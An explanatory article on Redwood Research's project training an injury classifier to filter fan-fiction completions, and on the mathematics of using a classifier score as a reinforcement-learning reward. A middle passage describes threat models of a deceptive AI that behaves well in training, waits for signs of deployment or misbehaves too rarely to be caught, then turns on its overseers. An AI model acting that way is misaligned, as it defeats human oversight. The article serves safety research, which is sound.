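# Training a Language Model Never to Produce Prohibited Content, with a Classifier as the Reward

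## What does it mean to forbid a language model something?

Developers sometimes want a language model never to produce one kind of content, such as descriptions of injury, but otherwise to write as well as it did before. One approach is to train a second model, called a classifier, to recognise the unwanted content, and to use its scores either to discard bad outputs or to retrain the language model not to produce them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on this with fan fiction in 2021 and 2022, and chatbot developers have since built similar safety rewards. It is difficult to ensure that a language model never produces the unwanted content, because it works by probabilities.

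### Probabilities, rewards and scores

Given a text prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole continuation. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over continuations, and generating text means drawing from it. In a prompt from Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a popular account of Redwood's experiment, a villain vows that nobody will take him alive, raises his gun and fires. Suppose a model can produce only three endings: the hero dodges (60%), the gun turns out to be empty (30%), or the bullet hits the hero (10%).

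Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material, which shifts these probabilities. Redwood Research fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a freely available model, on fan fiction. The team picked the stories in alphabetical order of file path, so almost all of them were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a man in the prompt asked the narrator's name, the fine-tuned model filled in "Alex" about 70% of the time.

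Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities without giving the model any text to imitate. The model writes something, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the gunshot example, the reward could be 1 if the hero is unhurt and 0 otherwise. Enough training would shift the bad ending's 10% probability to other endings. But this reward is the same for every ending in which the hero is unhurt, so a model that ended every story with an empty gun would score 1 every time.

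KL divergence measures that kind of drift. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over all the endings, weighted by their new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the developer deletes the injury and rescales the other two endings to 67% and 33%, each becomes 1/0.9 times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. For the generator that always empties the gun, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. Neither generator injures the hero, but the first keeps far more of the original's way of writing.

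The classifier takes a prompt and an output and estimates the probability that the output breaks the rule. The developer rejects every output that scores above a chosen threshold. Astral Codex Ten tried Redwood's classifier with the threshold at 0.8%. A sentence in which a friendly wizard makes a nuclear bomb fizzle out of existence scored 47.69%. This is a false positive, because the filter would reject the sentence although nobody comes to harm. A sentence in which a man sits in his fireplace and lets the flames lap at his flesh scored only 0.1%, which makes it a false negative, an output that breaks the rule but that the classifier accepts. A lower threshold rejects more outputs that break the rule, but also more harmless ones.

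### A rule and a preference

A constraint, as used here, is a yes-or-no rule that every output must satisfy. A preference is weaker, because it favors fewer violations but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose a developer scores sentences for quality and subtracts five points if a sentence includes an injury. If the injury makes a sentence six points better, the generator gains a point by including it. A constraint against injuries would forbid that sentence no matter how much the injury improved it.

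The two require different measures of success. Average-case performance is how well a system does over the prompts it usually receives. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the prompt it handles worst, whether or not anyone has found that prompt yet. If a story generator handles 99,999 prompts without incident and writes a stabbing on the next, it has broken its constraint despite its excellent average-case performance.

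For most purposes it makes sense to improve a model's average performance, since no single mistake matters much. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the main report on Redwood's project, addresses settings where one mistake could be a catastrophe. The goal there is to avoid even one catastrophic failure for as long as the system is in use. Failures can go unnoticed in training in two ways. Some appear only on unusual inputs, which an adversary or a change of circumstances may produce. Others can occur on ordinary inputs but are so improbable that a training run is unlikely to reveal one.

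In practice, researchers replace "never" with a failure rate and try to lower it. They count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in a thousand. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, discussed the target with Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that scores on academic benchmarks for robustness against deliberate attack might be around 50%, while Redwood wanted as many nines as it could get on ordinary prompts. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, written in November 2021, Paul Christiano spoke of ten to thirty nines. Ten nines still allows one failure in ten billion outputs. Others on the project were less sure how literally to take "never", and thought the aim might be enough nines to require something new. In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that it had originally aimed for a system that,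 as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion, and conceded that the project had fallen short.

### The problem as Redwood stated it

Ziegler and colleagues start from a base generator π, which takes an input x and produces an output y that may differ each time. They add a predicate c(x, y), which equals 1 if the output is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. During training, an overseer can evaluate c on any new example, but doing so for every output once the system is in use would be too slow or too expensive. Otherwise, the developer could solve the problem by running c on each output and blocking the catastrophes.

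The remaining ingredient is a measure of ordinary good performance, R. It is the average, over the inputs the system normally receives, of a score r for each output:

R(π) = E[ r(x, π(x)) ]

The task is to modify π so that it produces far fewer catastrophes on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while keeping R close to its original value.

In the injury project, x is three sentences from a story and y is the sentence that follows. The predicate c equals 1 when y introduces an injury to a living being in the story or makes an existing injury worse. Human contractors evaluated c by reading and labelling examples. Human raters also judged quality, and r is the fraction of the time that a rater prefers y to another sentence that the base generator wrote for the same prompt. A score of 50% means that the constraint has not reduced quality.

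Nobody can pay a person to read every sentence a deployed generator writes, so the researchers trained a classifier, ĉ, on the contractors' labels to stand in for c. A developer can use ĉ as a filter, drawing outputs from the base generator until ĉ accepts one, which is called rejection sampling. The developer can also use ĉ's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the generator learns to write acceptable text at the first attempt. Ziegler and colleagues only filtered, and mentioned reinforcement learning as the remedy if repeated sampling proved too slow. With either method, the developer checks outputs against ĉ but cares about c, and a false negative is an output that ĉ accepts but c rejects.

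Ziegler and colleagues kept c separate from the quality score r, although in principle they could have merged the two by giving r a hugely negative value whenever an injury occurs. They did this so that ordinary machine-learning methods could improve r while methods designed for rare failures could be applied to a simpler question. The main method for rare failures is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs on which a model fails and then train it on them.

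The merged score seems awkward to use because a test can easily miss rare violations. Suppose one output in 100,000 breaks the rule, and the penalty is a million points. The true average loss is then ten points per output. But if a developer tests a thousand outputs, there is a 99% chance that none breaks the rule, in which case the measured loss is zero. A larger penalty would not make the developer any more likely to find a violation.

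Quality still needs its own measurement, because a classifier that rejects everything has no false negatives. Ziegler told Filan that the quality score was an attempt to measure the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up for safety. Ziegler thought it better motivated than a plain count of false positives. That seems right for a filter that can sample again, because a needless rejection does little damage to the text if the replacement reads just as well.

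Redwood also deliberately chose a prohibition that requires human judgement over one that a short program can check. In the cases that worry safety researchers, nobody can write the rule as code. An automatic checker would also have tempted the team to consult it far more often than anyone could consult a real overseer. Filan records Ziegler's view that a toy problem may or may not resemble the real one in many respects, and that researchers have to decide which to keep.

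### Why injuries?

Ziegler and colleagues call the prohibition "an arbitrary choice". They wanted a task simple enough that they could push reliability to levels seldom studied in machine learning, a large team of non-experts could recognise failures, and small models could perform acceptably. The rule still needed detailed definition. Astral Codex Ten mentions an eight-page document of edge cases, under which hurting a vampire counts as an injury but hurting a zombie does not. According to Redwood Research, damage to robots was exempt, and the labellers asked about the Terminator, who is a cyborg.

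The exercise was worthwhile because it resembled a problem that future developers may face. Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, argued at the outset that developers may one day have a very powerful system, some behaviour that it must never engage in, such as killing everyone or deceiving its creators, and a slow test for whether a given action is of that kind. They will then want a version of the system that never does the bad thing and is otherwise as useful as before. Researchers could work on a similar problem with the models of 2021, using describing an injury as the forbidden behaviour and a team of paid readers as the slow test.

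Christiano, who had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, and who warned readers that both roles might have biased him, described two dangers from AI. A system could become so capable that people cannot tell whether its plans are terrible until they have carried them out. A system could also behave well in training, while humans are in control, and turn on them after deployment. The injury project is relevant to the second danger. One possible remedy is to run the system on many simulated situations in which it could do serious harm, and correct it whenever it tries. Looking for stories that an injury classifier misses is practice for finding those situations. In both cases, Christiano argued, the task itself is easy and requires little new knowledge of the world, but the usual training methods leave a model unreliable in rare cases.

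Ziegler drew the parallel more closely in conversation with Filan. A deceptive system could wait for an unmistakable sign that training was over, and searching for strange inputs on which the classifier fails is a rough test for that. It could also misbehave at random, rarely enough that the misbehavior probably wouldn't show up in training but often enough that it probably would in wide deployment. Measuring the failure rate on ordinary prompts is a rough test for this kind of misbehavior.

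Shlegeris and Christiano both acknowledged limits to the comparison. Christiano thought the deepest difference was that a story generator's mistakes are unintentional. It does not wait for an opportunity or search for the overseer's blind spots. Christiano guessed that this and related differences made the project less valuable by a factor closer to two than to a hundred. Shlegeris acknowledged that the full-scale problem would involve difficulties absent from the toy version and require techniques that the models of the time were too weak to support.

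That weakness also blurred what counted as a failure. In one of the project's examples, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reports that a few of them "were successful". Some of Redwood's classifiers labelled this harmless. Smaller language models continued the passage as though nothing had happened to Fil, whereas the largest GPT-3 model of the time picked up the implied injury. At that stage Shlegeris did not count such cases as serious failures, because the generator had missed the injury too, but was unsure whether this was right. The catastrophes that motivate the research involve a system that knows what it is doing, so a classifier's mistake on an obscure sentence is at best weak evidence about them.

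The toy task also consists of single sentences, while an agent in the world takes a series of actions. Filan pointed out that such an agent could steer towards a situation that no test had covered and fail only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, which the overseers should detect and stop. He granted that it was hard to devise a measure for it when the team had no systems that tried to steer their future this way.

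## How is the classifier built, and where is its threshold set?

Redwood's classifier had to predict how a person would judge a single sentence of fan fiction. The team wrote down what counts as an injury, paid contractors to label more than 350,000 examples, trained a model on about half of them, and looked for the strictest threshold whose effect readers would barely notice.

### The definition

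Ziegler and colleagues call the generator's sentence a completion. The labellers' instructions explained the rule against new or worsened injuries to "a living person or animal". Labellers had to go by the most natural reading of the text, and an old injury counted as worsened if the completion revealed it to be more serious than the prompt suggested. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death both counted. The injury also had to have begun by the end of the completion, so a bomb that would go off in twenty seconds did not count.

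That phrase can be hard to apply to fan fiction. According to Astral Codex Ten, dragons, elves and werewolves are protected like vampires, while skeletons are exempt like zombies. Shlegeris mentioned a body of fan fiction with many fights between characters who at first seem not to be sentient but turn out to be. The right label for such a fight depends on how much of the plot the labeller knows.

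Ziegler later told Filan that the definition had been too broad. The instructions counted many ambiguous cases as injuries, which made sense for training, but missed borderline cases then also counted as failures in the tests. Ziegler would have preferred a narrow definition of the failures that matter and a wider one for training. The gap between the two would have been a safety margin, because a classifier that made mistakes near the edge of the wide definition could still catch everything inside the narrow one.

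### Snippets and labels

The prompts came from a 300-gigabyte archive of stories from the website fanfiction.net. The team's software picked four consecutive sentences, kept the first three as the prompt, and replaced the fourth with one from the generator, the fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. This gave the classifier practice on the kind of text it would have to filter. The software identified sentences by counting periods, so an ellipsis typed as three dots counted as three sentences, and some prompts are only fragments.

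In a test set of 100,033 snippets (a snippet is a prompt with its completion), only 2,447 completions, or 2.4%, contained an injury. Labellers reading random snippets would have spent nearly all their time on harmless text, so the team devised rules of thumb for finding violent passages. One rule matched "sliced" near a weapon word such as "sword", with no food word such as "bread" nearby. The team chose snippets whose original fourth sentence fitted such a rule, then replaced that sentence with the generator's as usual. In the resulting training set of 166,210 snippets, 10% were injurious.

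More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" without knowing where a snippet came from. To check that they understood the task, Redwood's staff had them label ten snippets and compared the answers with their own. Most training snippets (89%) received a single label. Where labels conflicted, a staff member's answer took priority, then the most common answer, then, in a tie, the more injurious one. Training treated every "Unsure" as a "Yes". This rule and the tie-break push the classifier towards rejecting doubtful sentences.

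Two people labelled each snippet in the test set, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 391 snippets, which is only 0.4% of the set but about a sixth of the number of injuries in it. Most snippets are plainly harmless, so the disagreements are probably concentrated among the few that are not, which would mean people agreed less about injuries than the overall figure suggests.

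### Training the classifier

The team built the classifier from DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. DeBERTa reads a whole passage at once, whereas GPT-Neo writes text one token at a time, and developers mostly use DeBERTa to classify text. Fine-tuning on labelled snippets moved its scores towards 1 for injurious completions and towards 0 for harmless ones. The penalty for each snippet was the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label.

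With nine harmless snippets for every injurious one, a classifier can do fairly well by giving everything a low score. The team therefore upsampled the injurious snippets, repeating them up to five times in the training data. Repeating all of them five times would raise their share from 10% to about 36%. Upsampling seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

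Upsampling also inflates the scores. Showing every injurious snippet five times multiplies the odds of injury in the training data by five, so a model that fitted that data perfectly would give a score of 0.18% to a completion whose real chance of being injurious was about 0.036%. Shlegeris described an early version of the classifier as extremely uncalibrated, with a score of 10% corresponding to a much lower chance of injury. A filter can still work with inflated scores, because it only needs the classifier to rank dangerous sentences above harmless ones, and the developer can set the threshold wherever it works best.

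Redwood trained four versions of the classifier. The baseline learned only from the story snippets. The other three also learned from successive batches of examples designed to fool the classifier. These replaced an equal number of snippets, so each version had 166,210 training examples. For each version, Redwood trained 25 models, using five random seeds and five learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters), and kept the one with the fewest false negatives.

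### Choosing the threshold

Redwood wanted the lowest threshold that had little effect on quality. Raters measured quality by comparing two completions of the same prompt and picking the better one or calling a tie, which counted as half a win for each. A win rate of 50% against the base generator means no loss of quality.

Ziegler and colleagues collected one set of ratings that could be used to estimate quality at every candidate threshold for all four classifiers. The more obvious method, generating and rating filtered text at each threshold, would have required new ratings for every threshold and every classifier. Instead, their raters compared pairs of unfiltered completions, between 4 and 100 pairs for each prompt. To estimate the quality at a given threshold, the team took only the completions that scored below it and calculated how often those had won. If no completion for a prompt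 scored below the threshold, that prompt counted as a complete loss.

Difficult prompts needed more pairs. If a fraction r of completions passes, a developer must draw ln(0.1) / ln(1 − r) completions to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one that passes. For r = 10%, this is about 22. The team used this formula to set the number of pairs, with r as the fraction that passed at a very strict threshold of 0.07%.

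It then chose, for each classifier, the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality was entirely above 48%. Requiring the whole interval, rather than just the estimate, to exceed 48% made it less likely that a lucky batch of ratings would lead to too strict a filter. As a check, raters compared one filtered and one unfiltered completion for each of 5,000 randomly chosen prompts.

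| Classifier's training data | Threshold | Measured quality | Harmless completions rejected | Prompts with nothing accepted (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.174% | 49.3% ± 0.71 | 25.5% | 4 |
| Plus hand-written attacks | 0.208% | 49.6% ± 0.72 | 27.0% | 3 |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 0.174% | 49.2% ± 0.73 | 27.8% | 9 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 49.4% ± 0.67 | 24.5% | 13 |

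All four results are slightly below 50%, so there was probably a small loss, though the confidence interval includes 50% for three of the classifiers. These results are surprisingly good for a filter that rejects a quarter of all harmless sentences. For example, all four classifiers rejected a sentence in which a character "stated that it didn't hurt" and everyone then goes back to practising.

The filter can make such mistakes without much loss of quality because a story can continue in many ways that are about equally good. Filan contrasted this with Go, where a player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed that the open-ended task had made it easier to maintain quality, and guessed that being as conservative on a more constrained task would significantly reduce performance. The thresholds in the table are therefore a poor guide to how strict a filter on, say,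 computer code could be.

The system draws up to 100 completions for each prompt and outputs nothing if the classifier rejects them all, which happened for a few prompts. Some of these made an injury hard to avoid, such as one in which Mario is trapped in an underground city that will blow up in 30 seconds. Others were medical, such as an encyclopaedic passage about irregular heartbeats. A few seem entirely innocent, including a recipe for a potion with daisy roots and a scene in which someone fishing feels a tug on the line. These prompts all counted as losses in the raters' comparisons, but even 13 losses in 5,000 lower the quality score by only about 0.13 percentage points.

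### How far filtering moves the generator

Win rates measure what readers notice. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities themselves have changed, and for a filter there is a simple formula for it. Take a single prompt x, and let a(x) be the acceptance rate, the probability that the classifier accepts a completion drawn from the base generator π. Filtering gives rejected completions a probability of zero and divides the probabilities of the others by a(x), so that they again sum to one. The result is the filtered distribution, written π̃:

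π̃(y | x) = π(y | x) / a(x) for every accepted y, and 0 for every other y

Every completion that survives has therefore become more likely by the same factor, 1/a(x), so the average logarithm is simply the logarithm of that factor:

KL(π̃ ‖ π) = ln(1 / a(x)) = −ln a(x)

The divergence is 0.69 nats if the classifier accepts half of the completions and 4.6 nats if it accepts one in a hundred. A divergence of 0.5 nats corresponds to an acceptance rate of e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

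No generator that avoids every rejected completion can stay closer to the base generator than this. For any such generator q,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π̃) − ln a(x)

The first term on the right is zero if q is the filtered distribution and positive otherwise. In the earlier gunshot example, deleting the injury gave a divergence of 0.11 nats, while always emptying the gun gave 1.2. The difference of 1.1 nats comes from an avoidable change of style.

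The figure of 0.5 comes from Redwood's own work. Ziegler and colleagues explain their thresholds in two ways. Their main text describes the 48% rule, but an appendix says they set the same thresholds by limiting the KL divergence from the unfiltered generator to 0.5. They also used this limit when choosing among their 25 models. The two explanations may be compatible, because some prompts can be much harder than others.

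Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of completions for each of nine prompts and 10% for a tenth. If the generator writes one completion per prompt, the classifier accepts 82% of them on average. If the generator must instead retry each prompt until the classifier accepts a completion, the tenth prompt takes ten attempts on average, as many as the other nine together. The generator then makes an average of 20 attempts to get 10 accepted completions, an acceptance rate of 50%. The average divergence is 0.33 nats, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 72%, between the other two.

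Redwood's numbers follow the same pattern. Its classifiers accepted about 75% of random completions but only 40–50% of those proposed during rejection sampling. An average of 0.5 nats implies an acceptance rate of 61%, which lies between the two, as expected, so both rules could well have led to roughly the same thresholds. During rejection sampling, the model had to generate two to two and a half sentences, on average, for each one the filter accepted.

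On a hard prompt, the filtered distribution can look very strange. Astral Codex Ten tried a scene in which a plane drops a nuclear bomb, with the threshold at 0.8%. The classifier rejected all the completions shown except one, the start of an author's note saying that this was the writer's first fan fiction. Nobody had trained the generator against the classifier, so it was no more likely to write such a note than before, although Astral Codex Ten jokes that it was using author's notes as a workaround.

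### Why easy prompts flatter the quality score

An author's note in the middle of a bombing scene would presumably lose most comparisons with an ordinary sentence. This hardly affects the average, because few prompts involve scenes like that.

On any one prompt, the unfiltered completion has a probability a of being one that the classifier would have accepted anyway. In that case both completions come from the same distribution, and the filtered one wins half the time by symmetry. Filtering can change the result only in the remaining cases. If w is the probability that an accepted completion beats a rejected one, the quality on that prompt is

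½a + (1 − a)w

For a prompt about a quiet conversation over breakfast, a may be close to 1. Replacements are then rare, so quality stays close to 50% however bad they are. If the filter lost every comparison on 1% of prompts and quality stayed at 50% on the rest, its overall quality would be 49.5%, slightly higher than the 49.4% Redwood measured for its final classifier.

The score of 49.4% would also fit a more worrying explanation, that the whole loss in quality came from replacing the roughly 2.4% of unfiltered completions that contain an injury. In that case, the replacements would have won only a quarter of their comparisons. Redwood's figures cannot rule this out, but they do not show that it happened, since the classifier also rejects many harmless sentences and some of the loss may come from replacing those.

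Shlegeris saw this problem during the project. He estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so an average over random excerpts mostly measures how well the filter does on easy cases. He accepted that quality was probably low on prompts with no realistic harmless continuation, but those were rare, and the team had defined quality over all prompts. A reader suggested a separate test on prompts where the original author had written an injury but a harmless sentence would also have been plausible. That seems the right way to measure how much the constraint reduces quality, but the published scores all come from random prompts.

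The raters' task was also fairly undemanding. Ziegler told Filan that they had a few short instructions and 30 examples, and looked for a coherent, grammatical sentence that made sense in the story. They judged only one sentence at a time. Ziegler thought this might be "easy mode" compared with generating a whole story, and he expected a story filtered sentence by sentence to become rather boring after a while. He also said that the generator, which often mentioned Alex Rider, might have set a low standard for the filtered version to match, though the examples looked acceptable.

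Win rates also need not be transitive. Readers may prefer generator A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shlegeris thought this did little harm here, because the team compared every filtered generator with the same base generator. Still, a classifier scoring 49.6% would not necessarily beat one scoring 49.2% if raters compared the two directly.

### Which examples deserve a label?

Generating snippets costs almost nothing, but human labels cost money, so a developer with a limited budget has to choose which snippets to send to the labellers. People who followed Redwood's project disagreed about how to choose them.

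Shlegeris advised labelling completions that the classifier only just accepts. If the threshold is 1%, a completion that scores 30% is rejected whatever its true label, so labelling it cannot reveal a false negative. Among accepted completions, those just below the threshold are the most likely to be false negatives. If the scores are calibrated, completions that score 0.9% should be injurious nine times as often as those that score 0.1%.

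One reader objected that the developer should label completions that score near 50%, because those labels carry the most information. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information when the odds are even, but about 0.08 bits on average when they are 1 in 100. The reader's main point was that a score of 1% describes the classifier's uncertainty, since the sentence either contains an injury or does not. The threshold matters when the filter is in use, but training should reduce uncertainty wherever it is greatest. A classifier that learns why a puzzling sentence is injurious may do better on many other sentences, including some it currently accepts.

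Another reader defended Shlegeris, arguing that the aim is to make fewer wrong decisions at the threshold. Raising an injurious sentence's score from 0.9% to 1.1% prevents a failure, while raising it from 50% to 100% changes no decision, because the filter would have rejected the sentence anyway. A third contributor suggested that the choice of which sentences to label depends on how much retraining changes the scores. If it changes them only slightly, only sentences close to the threshold can cross it, so those are the ones to label.

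This last argument leaves out generalisation, as its author admitted, and generalisation is what the objection relies on.

Shlegeris had two purposes in mind, measuring the classifier's reliability and improving it. Shlegeris is clearly right about measurement, since only an accepted completion can be a false negative. Whether the same approach is best for training the classifier is an empirical question.

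Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood noticed that cross-entropy, like labelling examples scored near 50%, doesn't focus on the threshold. Cross-entropy rewards the classifier as much for moving an injurious example from 50% to 100% as for moving it from 1% to 2%, but with a threshold of 2%, only the second change matters. They designed several loss functions that put more weight on the region around the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones. This is slight evidence against concentrating training on the threshold, but the team collected no rigorous data on these trials, and reweighting existing examples is different from labelling new ones.

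As a third policy, the team trained several classifiers and labeled the snippets on which they disagreed. Ziegler told Filan that this made better use of each label than the usual approach, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

### No free lunch

Shlegeris thought there was a limit to what any search for the classifier's mistakes could achieve, and called it a kind of "no-free-lunch theorem". If a developer has a method for finding snippets that the classifier probably gets wrong, the developer could also run that method while the filter is in use and reject whatever it flags. The method would then be part of the classifier, and the remaining mistakes would be those the method could not find.

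For example, a developer might look for completions that the main classifier accepts but a second model flags as dangerous. If the second model detects dangers that the first misses, combining their scores immediately gives a better filter. The developer might also be suspicious of a prompt if the classifier rejected 99 completions before accepting the hundredth. The filter could account for this too, by lowering its threshold after each rejection.

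A reader proposed steering the generator towards violent text and having people check whatever the classifier accepted. Shlegeris doubted that this would find the important mistakes, because the generator might represent violence the same way the classifier did. In September 2021 the team's best classifier had accepted a sentence in which the narrator drops a baby while running across a room. Shlegeris suspected that the model did not represent this as an injury at all, in which case a search for the most violent text would never find it.

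Shlegeris recognised that the argument has practical limits. Running several models on every sentence takes a lot of computation, so it can still make sense to use them during training and teach a single classifier to imitate their combined judgement. Filan made the more basic objection that a model trained to find the classifier's weaknesses would send new examples to human labellers, whose answers would give the classifier new information. Ziegler agreed that the paper had somewhat overstated the point and that such a model could be a good way to explore. He still held that a model starting with the same knowledge as the classifier, and given little new data, should not be able to reliably produce examples the classifier gets wrong.

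## How does the classifier's score become a reward?

A filter repeats its work for every sentence, generating and checking candidates until one passes. Reinforcement learning moves this work into training.

In 2021, Redwood planned to distil the filter into a single generator once the classifier was good enough, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Shlegeris expected success at this second step to be much easier to measure, because a classifier can check an output far more cheaply than a person can. This check shows how well the generator matches the filter, but not how often both are wrong. In the end, Ziegler and colleagues tested only the filter, so the evidence on how the second step works in practice comes from other groups.

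### One training step

Training begins with two copies of the base generator. One copy changes and the other stays fixed for comparison. Each step has four parts:

1. The generator writes one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. The classifier scores each output, and the score becomes the reward r.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty for drift, β · ln(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)), where π is the generator in its current state and π0 is the base generator.
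4. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that outputs with an above-average result become more likely and the others less likely.

The number β sets how heavily the generator is penalized for drifting from the base generator. If the generator becomes three times as likely as the base generator to write some sentence, then at β = 0.1 that sentence's reward drops by 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11 points. The average penalty over everything the generator writes is β times its KL divergence from the base generator.

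To train the generator, the program raises or lowers the log-probability of each output in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. Over many samples, this increases the average reward. The program uses this method because it can't backpropagate the classifier's score through the text to the generator's weights. The generator picks whole tokens at random, and a token can't change by a small amount.

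Most of the algorithms in use differ in how they choose the baseline and limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also clips the updates, so that once an output's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, pushing it further in the same direction brings no gain. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the additional network. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

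advantage of output i = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training for models that reason step by step, used eight outputs per prompt and β = 0.04 in its GRPO runs. If seven of the eight outputs are safe and earn 1, and the other earns 0, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each safe output then has an advantage of +0.38 and the unsafe one −2.65, so the update mostly makes the unsafe output less likely.

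If all eight outputs are safe, they all get the same reward, and the generator learns nothing about the rule from that group. If each output had a 2.4% chance of a violation, the rate in Redwood's random snippets, this would happen in 82% of groups, and the share would grow as the generator improved.

### What the training aims for

Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

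J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the second term matters. Without it, the best generator puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and nothing preserves the variety of the original generator. If a single output scores highest, the best generator writes only that output. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

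With the penalty, each prompt has exactly one best distribution over outputs:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a few lines. For a fixed prompt, the objective is a single sum over outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

Writing r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and combining the logarithms gives

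J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z · π\*(y), so

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the generator. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. The result is standard, and both *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) include a version of this proof.

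For a yes-or-no rule, the reward can be 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. The formula then multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−1/β). Redwood's base generator violated the rule 2.4% of the time, or odds of about 0.0246 to 1. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.135, and the optimal model violates the rule about 0.33% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1/22,000, and the violation rate falls to about one in 900,000.

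All safe outputs become more likely by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. In the gunshot example, the hero's dodge would still be twice as likely as the empty gun. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the optimum approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches zero. But for any β above zero, every violation the base generator could write still has some probability.

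These figures also assume that every prompt is equally risky, but the formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose that, before training, a fight scene leads to an injury 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would still produce an injury 55% of the time. If scenes like this accounted for all of Redwood's violations, the overall rate would fall only from 2.4% to about 1.5%. A developer who chose β from the average rate could badly underestimate how often the riskiest prompts still lead to violations.

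### False negatives and unfinished training

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. The calculation above assumes that the classifier is perfect and that training reaches the optimum, so it leaves out both problems.

A false negative changes the target. The classifier gives it the same reward as a harmless sentence, so training has no reason to remove it. Suppose the classifier misses one violation in a hundred. The missed violations make up 0.024% of the base generator's outputs, and the optimum changes as follows:

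| β | Violations with a perfect classifier | Violations if the classifier misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 112 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 280 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 4,050 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 4,070 |

When β is large, the classifier's false negatives hardly matter, because most of the remaining violations are ones it recognises but the generator still sometimes writes. When β is below about 0.1, nearly all the remaining violations are false negatives, and lowering β further prevents almost none of them. False negatives even become slightly more common than they were before training, because some of the probability removed from rejected outputs moves to them.

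The classifier's mistakes can also favour a violation over harmless text. In Astral Codex Ten's trial, Redwood's classifier accepted the sentence about the man sitting in the flames and rejected the one about the wizard with the harmless bomb. If both sentences could follow the same prompt, a yes-or-no reward at β = 0.1 would multiply the ratio of the first sentence's probability to the second's by about 22,000.

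Failing to reach the optimum can matter more than any of this. With the β of 0.04 that Lee and colleagues used with GRPO, the formula implies that the odds of a violation would be about 70 billion times lower at the optimum. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but it still suggests that violations should almost disappear.

Harmful responses did not disappear in practice. The team trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, and computed a safety average from four percentages, where lower is better. Three were rates of harmful responses on different test sets, and one was the rate at which the model refused harmless requests. GRPO reduced the average only from 48.2% to 37.0%. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, provided the reward and also judged the harmful-response tests, so its false negatives cannot explain why harmful responses remained. More likely, training stopped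 far short of the optimum, or the improvement did not fully carry over from the training prompts to the test prompts. The formula describes the best response to each prompt but does not predict whether training on one prompt helps with another.

### An early trial with GPT-2

Researchers had tried a classifier as the reward before Redwood's project began. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write less text about behaviour that violates social norms. A classifier labelled each passage as normative (describing socially acceptable behaviour) or non-normative, and reinforcement learning penalised the model for text labelled non-normative.

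The punishment depended on a yes-or-no verdict. Instead of a KL penalty, the team used the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which also discourages a model from losing its ability to write. The theory above therefore doesn't describe the optimum of their objective.

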